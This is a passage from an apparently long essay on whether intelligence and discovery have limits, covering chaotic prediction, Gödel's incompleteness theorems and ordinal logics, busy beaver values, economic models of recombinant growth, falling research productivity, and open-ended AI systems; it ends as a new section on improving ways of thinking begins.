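Genewein and colleagues observe that adding computing power to brute-force search fails in practically every realistic domain, including chess. Progress has come from better ways of searching. Much of intelligence consists of finding shortcuts, so exponential growth in the number of possibilities limits computing power more severely than it limits intelligence. Where no shortcut exists, a more intelligent system has little advantage over a less intelligent one.

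### Chaos and prediction

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every day. An initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2ᵗ after *t* days, and the forecast is useless once the error passes a certain size. Measurements that are a thousand times more accurate postpone that moment by log₂ 1,000, or about ten days. Another thousandfold improvement adds another ten days. More thought cannot make up for the missing precision, because the information is not in the data.

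The machine learning researcher Neil Lawrence argues that beyond a certain time horizon, all predictions become too uncertain for more computing power to help (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*). Since intelligent decisions depend on predictions, he concludes that there is also a limit to how intelligent decisions can be.

Human history may be even harder to predict than the weather. Sotala cites a thought experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. If the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female, the 20th century would surely have been very different, but it is hard to see how anyone could know in what way.

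Some features of a chaotic system remain predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. An agent that can keep observing and correcting its course may also need only short-range predictions. A cyclist stays upright without knowing which way the bicycle will lean a minute from now. Lawrence's limit therefore matters most for plans that nobody can revise once they are underway.

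### What only observation can settle

If two theories agree about every observation so far, we can at best work out by reasoning which is more probable. In the earlier example with two buttons, even the best possible agent had to press one to find out which environment it was in.

An intelligent investigator can get by with fewer experiments, but only up to a point. Suppose that 1,000 theories are equally likely and that each experiment gives a yes-or-no answer. Testing the theories one at a time takes about 500 experiments on average, while always finding an experiment that rules out half of the remaining theories takes about ten. No investigator can do much better with yes-or-no experiments, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 cases. A more intelligent investigator might, however, invent an experiment with more than two possible outcomes.

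The need for new observations varies between fields. Sotala thinks that an AI system could master mathematics and software security largely from existing material, but would probably need new experiments for physics. He suggests that it could test its predictions of human behaviour against the many conversations recorded online, much as chess students try to guess the next move in a grandmaster's game.

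Recordings cannot fully replace taking part. They show how people responded to what somebody else did, and Genewein and colleagues note that watching others may not show what one's own actions would cause. For example, if doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who were already recovering, a record of who took it may not show whether it works.

### How much headroom do these limits leave?

Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but argues that they hardly constrain what AI could do in practice. Human intelligence is limited partly by the size of the birth canal, the brain's energy needs and slow nerve fibres. It would be a strange coincidence if greater intelligence stopped being useful at exactly the level where these constraints left us.

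He also sees specific ways to improve on people. According to Klein, people usually include only about three causal factors and six steps when they mentally simulate events, whereas computer models can have thousands of variables. Some human forecasters already see much further ahead than others. What counts as unpredictable can also change. Weather forecasting relied mostly on guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

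On this view, a superhuman system would not need a plan that covers every possibility. An expert at a board game usually cannot work out a winning strategy from the first move, but still beats a novice by responding better to each position. Similarly, an AI system might fail to foresee a rare event and still predict its consequences better than anyone else.

This is a good argument against placing the ceiling at the human level, but it does not show how far above that level the ceiling is. Sotala expects sharply diminishing returns to learning speed at some point, and says we do not know whether that point is near the human level. The room to improve on human performance probably varies a lot between tasks. It is large where people overlook information they already have or can consider only a few of the relevant factors, and small where the information does not exist yet, as with next month's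 weather.

Arle argues, to the contrary, that intelligence approaches an asymptote, a level it gets ever closer to but never reaches. The limits on prediction and observation lend this some support, because on any fixed task, an agent that already makes the best possible use of everything it can observe cannot improve its decisions. But the asymptote could be at any level. If it is far above human ability, Arle and Sotala can both be right, and they disagree in substance only if people are already close to it.

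## Does mathematics ever run out of things to discover?

Even if every fixed task has a ceiling, mathematics might supply new tasks for ever. In 1928 the German mathematician David Hilbert hoped mathematics could come closer to being finished. He asked whether mathematicians could settle every properly formulated statement, whether they could show by elementary means that their axioms never lead to a contradiction, and whether a mechanical procedure could decide what follows from the axioms. Welch describes in *Some Reflections on Alan Turing's Centenary* how all three answers turned out to be no. The English mathematician G. H. Hardy had expected that no such procedure existed and was glad, because with one "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end".

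### Gödel's incompleteness theorems

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. It may have infinitely many axioms, but a computer program must be able to list them. Peano arithmetic is the standard theory of the whole numbers, and Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF) is strong enough for almost all of modern mathematics. A theory is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation, and sound if everything it proves is true.

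In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved two incompleteness theorems about every consistent theory that includes a moderate amount of arithmetic. The first is that some statement in the theory's language is undecidable, meaning the theory can neither prove nor disprove it. The second is that the theory cannot prove its own consistency.

Gödel turned statements about proofs into statements about numbers. Suppose we give the symbol "0" the number 1 and "=" the number 2. We can then code the formula 0 = 0 as 2¹ × 3² × 5¹, which is 90. Since 90 has only one factorisation into primes, anyone can recover the formula from it. A proof is a list of formulas, so it can also be coded as a number, and "the theory proves this formula" becomes a claim about numbers that the theory itself can express.

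Gödel used this coding to construct a sentence, G, that amounts to "the theory does not prove G". If the theory proved G, it could also verify that proof, and so prove that G has a proof. That is the negation of G, so the theory would be inconsistent. A consistent theory therefore does not prove G, which is what G states, so G is true. A sound theory, which proves no falsehoods, cannot disprove G either.

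The second theorem follows because the theory can carry out most of this argument itself. It can prove "if this theory is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which is unprovable in the theory.

*Inexhaustibility* (Franzen, 2003) draws a positive consequence from these results. Whenever we recognise a system of axioms as correct, we can strengthen it by adding the statement that it is consistent. The book's opening chapter, *Introduction* (2017) in the publisher's online edition, quotes Gödel's version of the point, which is that nobody can consistently claim to see that certain axioms are correct and also that they contain all of mathematics. Anyone who sees that the axioms are correct also sees that they are consistent, which is a mathematical fact the axioms do not prove.

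### Adding consistency again and again

We can repeat the step as often as we like:

T₀ = Peano arithmetic

T₁ = T₀ + "T₀ is consistent"

T₂ = T₁ + "T₁ is consistent"

Each theory is stronger than the one before. If T₀ is sound, so are all the others, because each new axiom is true. We can combine T₀, T₁, T₂ and the rest into a single theory, T_ω. Ordinals are numbers that continue the count past infinity, and ω is the first ordinal after all the whole numbers. A program can still list the axioms of T_ω, so Gödel's theorems apply to it too, and we can go on to T_(ω+1) and beyond.

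In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), Turing asked whether a sequence of this kind eventually settles every problem. The answer seems to be yes for statements that every whole number passes some mechanical check, an important class that includes Goldbach's conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Turing proved that for every true statement of this form, some version of T_(ω+1) proves it.

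The catch is in the words "some version". An infinite list of axioms needs a rule that generates it, and different rules can generate the same list. Consider these two:

- the axioms of Peano arithmetic
- the axioms of Peano arithmetic and, if Goldbach's conjecture is false, the axiom 0 = 1

If Goldbach's conjecture is true, both rules give the same axioms. But the statement that the longer rule gives a consistent list implies the conjecture, because a counterexample would put 0 = 1 on the list. Adding that statement to Peano arithmetic therefore lets us prove the conjecture in a few lines. However, we would have no reason to accept the new axiom unless we already knew that the conjecture was true.

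The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing's and Feferman's Results on Recursive Progressions* gives a similar example to explain Turing's proof. The proof needs ω + 1 steps only because ω is the first stage at which one can introduce a contrived rule. It doesn't use the infinitely many consistency statements added along the way. Turing saw this and wrote that the theorem "as usual is of no value". Beklemishev and Pakhomov (2024) call this verdict remarkably pessimistic in *Automatic structures and the problem of natural well-orderings*.

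In 1962 the logician Solomon Feferman obtained a far stronger result by adding more at each step. His additions, known as uniform reflection, have the form "for every number, if the theory proves that the number has this property, then it does". With these additions, every truth of arithmetic has some sequence of extensions that proves it. This includes truths that a mechanical check of single numbers could not have refuted even if they were false. The twin prime conjecture, that there is always a larger pair of primes that differ by 2, is an example if it is true. Turing had conjectured that a weaker kind of reflection would be enough, and Feferman showed that it is not.

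*Feferman's completeness theorem* (Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger, 2024) gives simpler proofs and shows how long the sequences have to be. If the twin prime conjecture is true, a sequence of length ω + 1 proves it. However, Feferman's theorem is circular in the same way as Turing's, because recognising that a sequence is suitable is at least as hard as recognising the truth it proves.

### Why no procedure can choose the route

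No single sequence proves every true statement, even among those with the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. The sequence would yield a formal theory, which could not prove its own consistency, and the statement of that consistency has Goldbach's form because it amounts to "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1". A program also could not list reliable sequences that together prove all these truths, because we could combine them into one formal theory and Gödel's theorems would apply again. The difficulty has moved from proving theorems to choosing extensions, and no general procedure can make that choice.

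Some rules seem to describe an ordinal but actually lead back to themselves. Choosing one of these can produce a theory that proves its own consistency and is therefore inconsistent.

Logicians recognise some descriptions of ordinals as natural, and if they use only these, the length of a sequence is a useful measure of a theory's strength. But Beklemishev and Pakhomov report that nobody has found a general definition of "natural". Requiring descriptions to be easy to compute does not exclude contrived ones, and their own stricter approach, based on very simple machines, did not solve the problem either.

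Feferman (1998), in *Ordinal logics*, describes another remedy, admitting a description only after recognising that it is genuine. Turing had already suggested using only descriptions derived from one large ordinal, but he conceded that a single theory would then contain everything the sequences prove. Sequences restricted to safe descriptions can therefore prove only so much, and the sequences that reach every truth include some that we have no general way of recognising as genuine.

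### The busy beaver function

A sequence of whole numbers shows the same limits more concretely. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. At each step, its current state and the symbol it reads determine what it writes, which way it moves and which state comes next. Some machines eventually halt and others run for ever.

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó defined the busy beaver value S(*n*). It is the largest number of steps taken by any Turing machine with *n* states and two symbols that starts on a tape full of zeros and eventually halts. There are only finitely many such machines to compare, at most (4*n* + 1)²ⁿ, so S(*n*) always has a definite value.

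| States | Number of machines | Longest run that halts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1 |
| 2 | 6,561 | 6 |
| 3 | 4,826,809 | 21 |
| 4 | 6,975,757,441 | 107 |
| 5 | 16,679,880,978,201 | 47,176,870 |
| 6 | about 6 × 10¹⁶ | more than 2↑↑↑5 |

No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could find out whether any machine halts by running it for S(*n*) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. But no program can decide this for every machine.

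*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) recounts that two researchers found the winning machine for this value in 1989, and that a specialist predicted a year later that nobody would ever prove it was the winner. An online group, mostly amateurs, finished the proof in 2024. They reduced the problem to 181,385,789 machines and determined whether each one halts, using software to check every step of the proof. Thirteen machines needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, far too many to simulate one at a time.

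The sixth value, S(6), may be out of reach. The arrows in the table stand for repeated exponentiation. Take a tower of powers 2^(2^(2^...)) with 65,536 twos in it. The number 2↑↑↑5 is another tower of twos, with as many twos as the value of the first tower. Carving a digit into every atom in the cosmos would not make a measurable start on writing out S(6) (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Some six-state machines also pose what look like hard mathematical problems.

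Larger machines can encode famous problems. A 25-state machine searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture and halts if it finds one. If we knew S(25), we could in principle settle the conjecture by running the machine for that many steps.

Another machine searches for a contradiction in ZF by generating every possible proof and halting if one ends in 0 = 1. Suppose that ZF is sound and that this machine has *k* states. If ZF could prove the value of S(*k*), it could also prove, by an enormous but finite calculation, that the machine is still running after S(*k*) steps and so never halts. ZF would then have proved its own consistency, which is impossible. ZF therefore cannot prove the value of S(*k*), or of S(*n*) for any larger *n*, because adding unused states to the machine does not change what it does. The same argument shows that every sound theory can prove only finitely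 many busy beaver values.

BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, a page kept by the same online community, tracks how small such a machine can be. The first example, from 2016, had 7,910 states. The record fell to 432 in August 2025 and to 215 by 21 October 2026, with some help from AI systems. ZF can prove the value of S(5), so the first value it cannot prove is between S(6) and S(215). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson conjectures that it comes no later than S(20). The same is true of the more familiar ZFC, which is ZF plus the axiom of choice.

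The busy beaver values that a theory cannot prove would be extremely powerful axioms. Adding the true value of S(215) to Peano arithmetic, for example, would let us prove that ZF is consistent. If we measure a theory by how many busy beaver values it can prove, each sound theory has a limit, but there is no limit across all sound theories, because we could always add the next value as an axiom if we could find it.

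### Gödel's disjunction

Perhaps human mathematicians can keep finding the right new axioms even though no program can. Gödel considered this in a 1951 lecture. He concluded, as quoted in *Gödel's incompleteness theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (2019), that either the human mind infinitely surpasses any finite machine, even within pure mathematics, or some problems about whole-number equations are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that the mind could never solve them by any method. He allowed that both might be true.

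The reasoning concerns an idealised mind that has unlimited time and makes no mistakes. If a machine could generate exactly the statements that such a mind could ever prove, those statements would form a formal theory, and some truth would be missing from it. No human could prove that truth, however long people worked on it. If no machine could generate exactly those statements, the mind surpasses every machine.

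Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, largely because people can come up with new axioms. But he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either belief. Avron (2020), in *The Problematic Nature of Gödel's Disjunctions and Lucas-Penrose's Theses*, rejects even the disjunction, arguing that its concepts are too vague for a mathematical theorem to settle anything about them. This worry is reasonable, because it is far from clear that there is a definite set of statements that people "could ever prove". Much would depend on what they were taught and which axioms they came to find convincing.

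### The Lucas–Penrose argument

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's theorem shows the mind is not a Turing machine, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* explains. Suppose someone claims that a machine matches a human mathematician. The machine's output forms a theory with its own Gödel sentence, G. Lucas argued that the machine cannot prove G but the mathematician can see that G is true, so the two are not equivalent.

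However, Gödel's argument shows the mathematician only that G is true *if the theory is consistent*, and the theory can prove that too. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the theory is consistent. This seems safe enough for Peano arithmetic, but Lucas needs it for a machine that reproduces all human mathematical reasoning. If we are such machines, we would have to know that our own reasoning is consistent, and we may be unable to. *The Code of Mathematics* (2018) quotes Gödel's remark that the mind might be a finite machine that cannot completely understand its own functioning.

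Mathematicians have been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege thought his axioms for arithmetic were truths of logic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them.

*Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) points out that the recipe for turning a description of a machine into its sentence G is mechanical, so a machine could follow it as well as Lucas could. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, proves general theorems which imply that the arithmetic Lucas would end up with is inconsistent.

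The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in several books. According to *Artificial Intelligence is stupid and causal reasoning won't fix it* (2020), he concluded in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians do not find out what is true by using an argument they could know to be sound. His critics can accept much of this, because mathematicians might be following an algorithm that is sound although nobody could know it, or one that occasionally goes wrong. Penrose replies that the procedures available to mathematicians ought to be knowable. But people recognise faces without being able to describe how, and there is no obvious reason why a mathematician's judgement should be easier to describe.

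Raatikainen lists many logicians and philosophers, beginning with Gödel and Turing, who have found such arguments flawed. Gödel's disjunction therefore remains unresolved, and the incompleteness theorems give no reason to think that human mathematicians can escape a limit that applies to machines.

### More truths, but not necessarily more intelligence

Any sound theory leaves out some truths that could be added to it. A short program can generate the theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on forever without ever changing itself. It will keep proving new theorems, but it can never prove anything outside T_ω. Going beyond T_ω requires a better way of choosing axioms, much as Legg's more powerful predictors had to be more complex. Gödel's theorems show that such an improvement is always possible, but not that any mind will keep making it.

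They also do not show that the new truths will be worth knowing. The list 1 + 1 = 2, 1 + 2 = 3, 1 + 3 = 4 never ends either. The consistency of T₃₇ is harder to prove than these sums, but most mathematicians would learn nothing from it that they wanted to know about primes or geometry.

Most of the interesting mathematics could even fit into a finite space. Aaronson's *The Busy Beaver Frontier* suggests that the first hundred busy beaver values probably encode a huge portion of all interesting mathematical truth. People know five of those values, and if his conjecture about S(20) is right, at least 81 of the hundred cannot be proved in ZF.

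## Do new connections between ideas ever run out?

Outside mathematics, the usual argument that discovery can go on for ever is that people make most new things by combining existing ones, and the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of things to combine. One hundred ideas can form 4,950 different pairs. If a combination can include any number of them, there are 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10³⁰, because each idea is either in or out.

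In Live Science's *Can humanity run out of ideas?*, the philosopher David O'Hara compares the number of atoms in the universe, about 10⁸², with the number of possible arrangements on a Go board, about 10¹⁷². He concludes that if ideas are arrangements of things, we do not have time to run out of them. But both numbers are finite, and most arrangements of a Go board would never come up in a sensible game. The supply can be endless only if successful combinations become parts of new ones, as the light bulb did in desk lamps and headlights.

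### From slow growth to an explosion

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a review of economic models of innovation, shows what can happen when they do. Suppose we start with 100 ideas and test every pair. One pair in 100 turns out to be useful and joins the stock, and in the next round we test all the new pairs. If we round down, the numbers develop like this:

| Round | Ideas at the start | Untested pairs | New ideas |
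|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 49 |
| 2 | 149 | 6,076 | 60 |
| 3 | 209 | 10,710 | 107 |
| 4 | 316 | 28,034 | 280 |
| 5 | 596 | 127,540 | 1,275 |
| 6 | 1,871 | 1,572,075 | 15,720 |
| 7 | 17,591 | 153 million | 1.5 million |

The first four rounds together add fewer than 500 ideas, and the seventh adds about 1.5 million.

This takeoff depends on 1% of pairs being useful. Each new idea forms about 100 pairs with existing ideas, so at that rate it leads to about one further idea at first, and to more as the stock grows. If only one pair in 1,000 were useful, the first round would add four ideas. The second round would then have 406 new pairs to test, and most likely none of them would be useful. With 100 ideas to start from, the process dies out if the success rate is below about 0.5% and explodes if it is above that, like a nuclear chain reaction.

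Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) use a similar model to explain the Industrial Revolution. In it, people modify and combine existing goods to make new ones, which leads to a very long period of slow change followed by an inevitable, sudden takeoff. Estimates of income per person over the past two thousand years have roughly this shape. But other self-reinforcing processes also start slowly and then take off, so the fit is weak evidence for this model. The model also doesn't explain why income per person in rich countries has grown at a fairly steady percentage rate for the past hundred years instead of accelerating.

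### Weitzman's model of recombinant growth

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman had already proposed a reason why the explosion stops. He compares research to the work of an agricultural station that crosses existing plant varieties to get better ones. The crosses are easy to think of, but someone has to grow and test them.

Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, restate the model in a few equations. The ideas that joined the stock most recently create *H* new combinations, which Weitzman calls seed ideas. Society spends a share *s* of its output *Y* on developing them, so each seed idea gets *sY/H*. The chance that a seed idea becomes useful, π, is zero if nobody spends anything on it and rises with spending, though with diminishing returns. This gives:

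new useful ideas = *H* × π(*sY/H*)

While *H*, the number of seed ideas, is small, the supply of combinations limits progress, because extra money spent on the same few seed ideas soon stops helping. But *H* grows much faster than output, *Y*, so eventually there is very little money for each seed idea. If a share *s* of output is spent on developing seed ideas, each one gets *sY/H* on average. When this amount is small, the chance of success is roughly proportional to it, say *c* × *sY/H*. Multiplying by *H* gives the number of new ideas, which is roughly *c* × *sY* and no longer depends on *H*.

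Suppose spending $100,000 on a seed idea gives it a 1% chance of success, and spending $10,000 gives it a 0.1% chance. With a budget of $1 billion, we could develop 10,000 seed ideas at $100,000 each or 100,000 at $10,000 each. Either way, we should expect 100 useful ideas, so having ten times as many combinations to choose from makes no difference.

The earlier table shows how suddenly this can happen. If each test costs $1 million, the sixth round would cost less than 10% of US output in 2020, but the seventh would cost more than seven times that year's entire output. From then on, growth depends on the research budget. Useful ideas raise output, a fixed share of output pays for more research, and the economy settles into growth at a constant percentage rate. Weitzman concludes that growth is ultimately limited more by our ability to process new ideas into usable form than by our ability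 to generate them.

Even this growth is not guaranteed. Weitzman assumes that society always spends the same share of its output on research, whereas Tsur and Zemel let it choose the share that serves its members best. Some economies then grow forever, but others with the same arithmetic of combinations stop doing research and stagnate, either because the return on research is too low to justify consuming less now or because they start with too little capital.

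Weitzman also considered what would happen if ideas became harder to combine as they accumulated. In that case, growth can stop altogether.

### Choosing what to try

The French mathematician Henri Poincaré thought invention meant choosing among combinations of ideas, most of which are worthless. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* quotes his account of a sleepless night after drinking black coffee, when ideas collided until pairs of them "interlocked". By morning he had established that a new class of functions existed, and only had to write out the results.

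Poincaré added that "choose" was not quite the right word, because it suggests a buyer who examines every sample, and a lifetime would be too short for that. Useless combinations hardly ever entered his mind. How a mind could do this is a question for psychology, but the economics of discovery depends heavily on whether a mind can avoid useless combinations without examining each one.

In *Recipes and Economic Growth*, Jones (2021) gives combinations a much larger role than Weitzman does. In Jones's model, combinations differ in quality instead of simply being useful or useless. The light bulb, for instance, was valuable mainly because it was better than a candle, not because it gave people a second source of light.

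Suppose the quality of combinations follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the best combination so far scores 0, it takes two tries on average to find a better one. If the best scores 1, it takes about six tries, and if it scores 5, more than 3 million.

The best combination of ideas can keep improving without limit as new ingredients are added, because the number of combinations grows exponentially. If each combination's quality is an independent draw from a normal distribution, the best of *N* combinations beats the average by roughly √(2 ln *N*) standard deviations. Since *n* ingredients have 2ⁿ combinations, this lead is roughly proportional to √*n*, and doubling it takes about four times as many ingredients. If the number of ingredients grows at a constant percentage rate, the lead does too, but only half as fast. Even a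 huge number of combinations may therefore produce only a modest lead. The best of the roughly 10³⁰ combinations of 100 ingredients would beat the average by only 11 to 12 standard deviations.

Jones assumes that people can sort through all the combinations at no cost and spend money only on the promising ones. If they had to pay to test each one, the cost would soon outgrow any budget that rises at a constant percentage rate, and progress would slow. In this model, growth stays steady only if something like Poincaré's gift for ignoring useless combinations keeps working no matter how many there are.

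### Does research yield less than it used to?

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) compared research effort with progress in several fields. They defined research productivity as the rate of progress divided by the number of researchers. They usually estimated that number by dividing research spending by the wages of highly educated workers. For specific diseases, where spending is hard to separate, they counted scientific publications or clinical trials instead.

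The number of researchers needed to double the density of transistors on a chip every two years rose 18-fold. If research productivity had been constant, the same number of researchers would have been enough to sustain that rate of improvement.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
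| Wheat yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold |
| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease, clinical trials only | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| Cancer, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | 5-fold |
| US economy as a whole | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

The size of the fall in research productivity depends heavily on what counts as research. For chips, the fall ranges from 8-fold to about 350-fold, depending on which companies and projects are included. For cancer, the fall is only 1.2-fold if all publications count as effort. For cotton, productivity even rose if research on pests and weeds is included. But productivity fell in almost every case.

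Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, argues in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that some areas may slow down, but people will keep discovering new ones. The figure for the whole economy partly reflects this, because it includes growth from new industries. New industries have not kept research productivity from falling, but that doesn't mean people will stop finding them.

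A more serious objection is that constant percentage growth is a demanding standard. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip means adding 2,000 when it has 2,000, but 2 billion when it has 2 billion. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number by about 3 million. Research effort grew 18-fold over that period, so each researcher in 2014 was adding about 160,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in 1971. Bloom and colleagues accept that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title for their paper.

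This objection works for chips but not for corn or medicine. Corn yields only about tripled between 1960 and 2015, so the extra bushels per acre achieved per researcher also fell sharply. In medicine, Bloom and colleagues measured progress in new drugs and years of life saved, not in percentages. However, a count of new drugs does not show how much good each drug does.

Lower yields do not show that ideas are running out. In Jones's model, the current best keeps improving without limit even though it gets harder and harder to beat. But the figures do rule out, at least in the fields studied, the assumption that more ideas automatically make further progress easier.

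### New ingredients and new combinations

Most of the evidence on yields doesn't distinguish new ingredients from new combinations of old ones. In *Innovation through Recombination*, Teng (2025) made this distinction for patented anti-allergy drugs. A drug molecule contains functional groups, standard clusters of atoms that determine many of its properties. Teng classified the drugs by whether they used a functional group that had not appeared in an earlier drug.

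Between 1990 and 2010, 79% of the new drugs were new combinations of known groups, and only 13% introduced a new group. The share of drugs with new groups declined over time. Among drugs that entered clinical trials, those with new groups tended to be worth more to investors, and later patents cited them more often. In Teng's economic model, recombination can still sustain growth as new ingredients become rare. Without recombination, growth in the model falls by 80% in the short run and eventually to zero.

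The finding about growth comes from the model, not from observing what happens when recombination stops. The data also cover only one kind of drug, and not all of those drugs reached patients. A new combination of known groups could be a minor variation that adds little to existing treatments. Teng also cites work by Fort and colleagues, who found in 2025 that researchers produce more patents than before but that less economic growth follows from them. Perhaps new combinations are as easy to find as ever but less valuable.

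### The burden of knowledge

Discovery can get harder even if good combinations never become rarer. The economist Benjamin Jones found in 2009 that inventors were getting their first patent at older ages and that research teams were growing. Bloom and colleagues summarise his argument as saying that people have to learn more and more before they can push the frontier of knowledge forward. Economists call this the "burden of knowledge".

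Suppose a researcher can master 100 ideas. In a field of 200 ideas, the researcher can consider about a quarter of all pairs, but in a field of 10,000, only about one pair in 10,000. Working with a colleague who has mastered 100 other ideas, the researcher can consider 19,900 pairs instead of 4,950, but only if each can understand enough of what the other knows.

*Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2018 growth model by Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl that includes a similar limit. Each research team looks for useful combinations within the part of human knowledge it can access. More knowledge helps at first, but as the number of combinations grows, the team becomes less able to sort through them. Progress slows, although in this model it never stops.

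AI could help by searching sets of combinations too large for people and by pointing researchers to existing knowledge they would otherwise miss. In the model, access to more knowledge speeds up discovery both now and in the long run. But Agrawal and his colleagues doubt that better searching can keep up with the growing number of combinations for ever, because in any field there would eventually be too many for any machine to search. Just 266 ideas can be combined in about 10⁸⁰ ways, and the US patent office divides technology into more than 150,000 subclasses.

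No machine could test all of those combinations, but a good searcher would not have to. In the earlier timetable example, a program only had to consider 20 of the 100 choices because those 20 determined the rest. Scientific theories may similarly rule out most combinations of ideas before anyone tries them. The model's pessimistic conclusion about AI therefore depends on whether such shortcuts become less effective as knowledge grows, which nobody knows.

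### Systems that keep producing something new

Instead of counting combinations, one can ask whether a particular system keeps producing new things. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, call a system open-ended if an observer finds its products novel and learnable. The products could be aircraft designs, scientific theories or successive versions of a game-playing program.

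The observer tries to predict the products. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the expected error when someone who has seen the first *t* products predicts product number *T*. The two conditions are:

- **Novel:** for every *t* and every *T* after it, there is a later product *T′* with ℓ(*t*, *T′*) > ℓ(*t*, *T*).
- **Learnable:** if *t* < *t′* < *T*, then ℓ(*t′*, *T*) < ℓ(*t*, *T*).

Someone who stops learning will always meet something harder to predict than before, but seeing more of the products improves predictions of later ones.

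A television that shows only random static fails the test. No two pictures are the same, but once viewers have learned how the static behaves, there is nothing more to learn. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new kinds of static, the pictures are novel but not learnable, because viewers may be surprised each time and what they have seen does not help them predict the next kind.

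Whether a system is open-ended depends on the observer. An aerospace student might learn from a series of new aircraft designs, but a mouse could not understand them and a far more knowledgeable alien would find them obvious. The observer's memory matters too. Hughes and colleagues imagine someone who reads ever more difficult Wikipedia articles. The articles may seem open-ended until the reader starts to forget the earlier ones. A reader who has forgotten what a derivative is, for example, will find an article on the chain rule harder to follow.

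Human technology has stayed open-ended for humans partly because people compress knowledge into forms they can remember, which also eases the burden of knowledge. A machine with a better memory might keep learning from its own discoveries long after people stopped understanding them. New connections may therefore run out for people while the machine is still finding them.

The definition requires each surprise to be greater than some earlier one, but the increases can shrink like the terms of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., so unpredictability may never pass a fixed level. The products also don't have to be useful, only novel and learnable in whatever respect the observer has chosen to predict.

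### What artificial systems have achieved

Several AI systems have met this definition for a limited time. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the best human players, kept finding strategies that surprised experts, and people improved their play by studying them. But it could not discover anything outside Go, and it would run out of better strategies if it reached perfect play.

AdA, an agent trained in a simulated three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible tasks, learned to handle a growing range of unfamiliar tasks. After about a month of training, its abilities began to level off. Larger agents and larger sets of tasks gave better results, so Hughes and colleagues attribute the plateau to the limited size of both.

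Another system, POET, creates new terrains and trains agents to cross them. It sometimes moves an agent to a different terrain, and what the agent learns there can help it solve problems that direct training could not. But POET can create only the terrains its designers' description allows, and it will plateau once its agents can cross them all.

Hughes and colleagues also argue that language models trained on a fixed collection of data are not open-ended for an observer who can fully model that data, because the observer would eventually have nothing left to learn. No human could model all the data, so a language model may still seem open-ended to people. The argument also does not apply to models that developers keep retraining on new data, or to systems that check a model's suggestions against something outside the model. FunSearch, for example, combined a language model with an evolutionary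 search that kept the best programs, and found new results in pure mathematics.

Budd and Scarfe (2026), in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, are more sceptical. They argue that creativity needs constraints that rule out senseless moves, and that current AI systems have to get these constraints from outside. They consider the output of language models highly derivative when such constraints are missing. Their argument is philosophical, and they do not test how far such systems can go. If reviewers confirm the disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in October 2026, those results will be hard to dismiss as derivative. But even a major discovery does not show that a system can keep making discoveries for ever.

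### How many combinations are worth finding?

Suppose that 100 ideas can be combined in about 10³⁰ ways, and that 1,000 of those combinations are valuable. Each new idea doubles the number of possible combinations. If it also halves the share that are valuable, the number of valuable combinations stays at 1,000, however many ideas we add.

Now suppose the share of combinations that are valuable falls by 40% with each new idea. The number of valuable combinations then rises by 20% each time, so they never run out. But after ten more ideas, there are only about six times as many of them, and finding one by trying combinations at random takes about 165 times as long. Unless people or machines get better at searching, or have rapidly growing resources, most valuable combinations will remain out of reach.

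We can't infer from the number of possible combinations how quickly valuable ones become rarer or how the resources needed to find them change. The argument from combinations therefore needs a separate claim about each.

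## Can ways of thinking keep improving?

Endless truths and combinations are of little use to someone who keeps searching the same way. The program that adds one consistency statement after another never gets past T_ω, and a researcher who tries combinations at random soon runs out of money. For intelligence to keep growing, minds have to find better ways of thinking, and those might run out even if mathematics does not.

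In *An Advent of Thought*, Kaarel (2025) argues that improvements in ways of thinking will never run out. The notes appeared on the forum LessWrong, where Kaarel signs with a first name only.

### Finite and infinite problems

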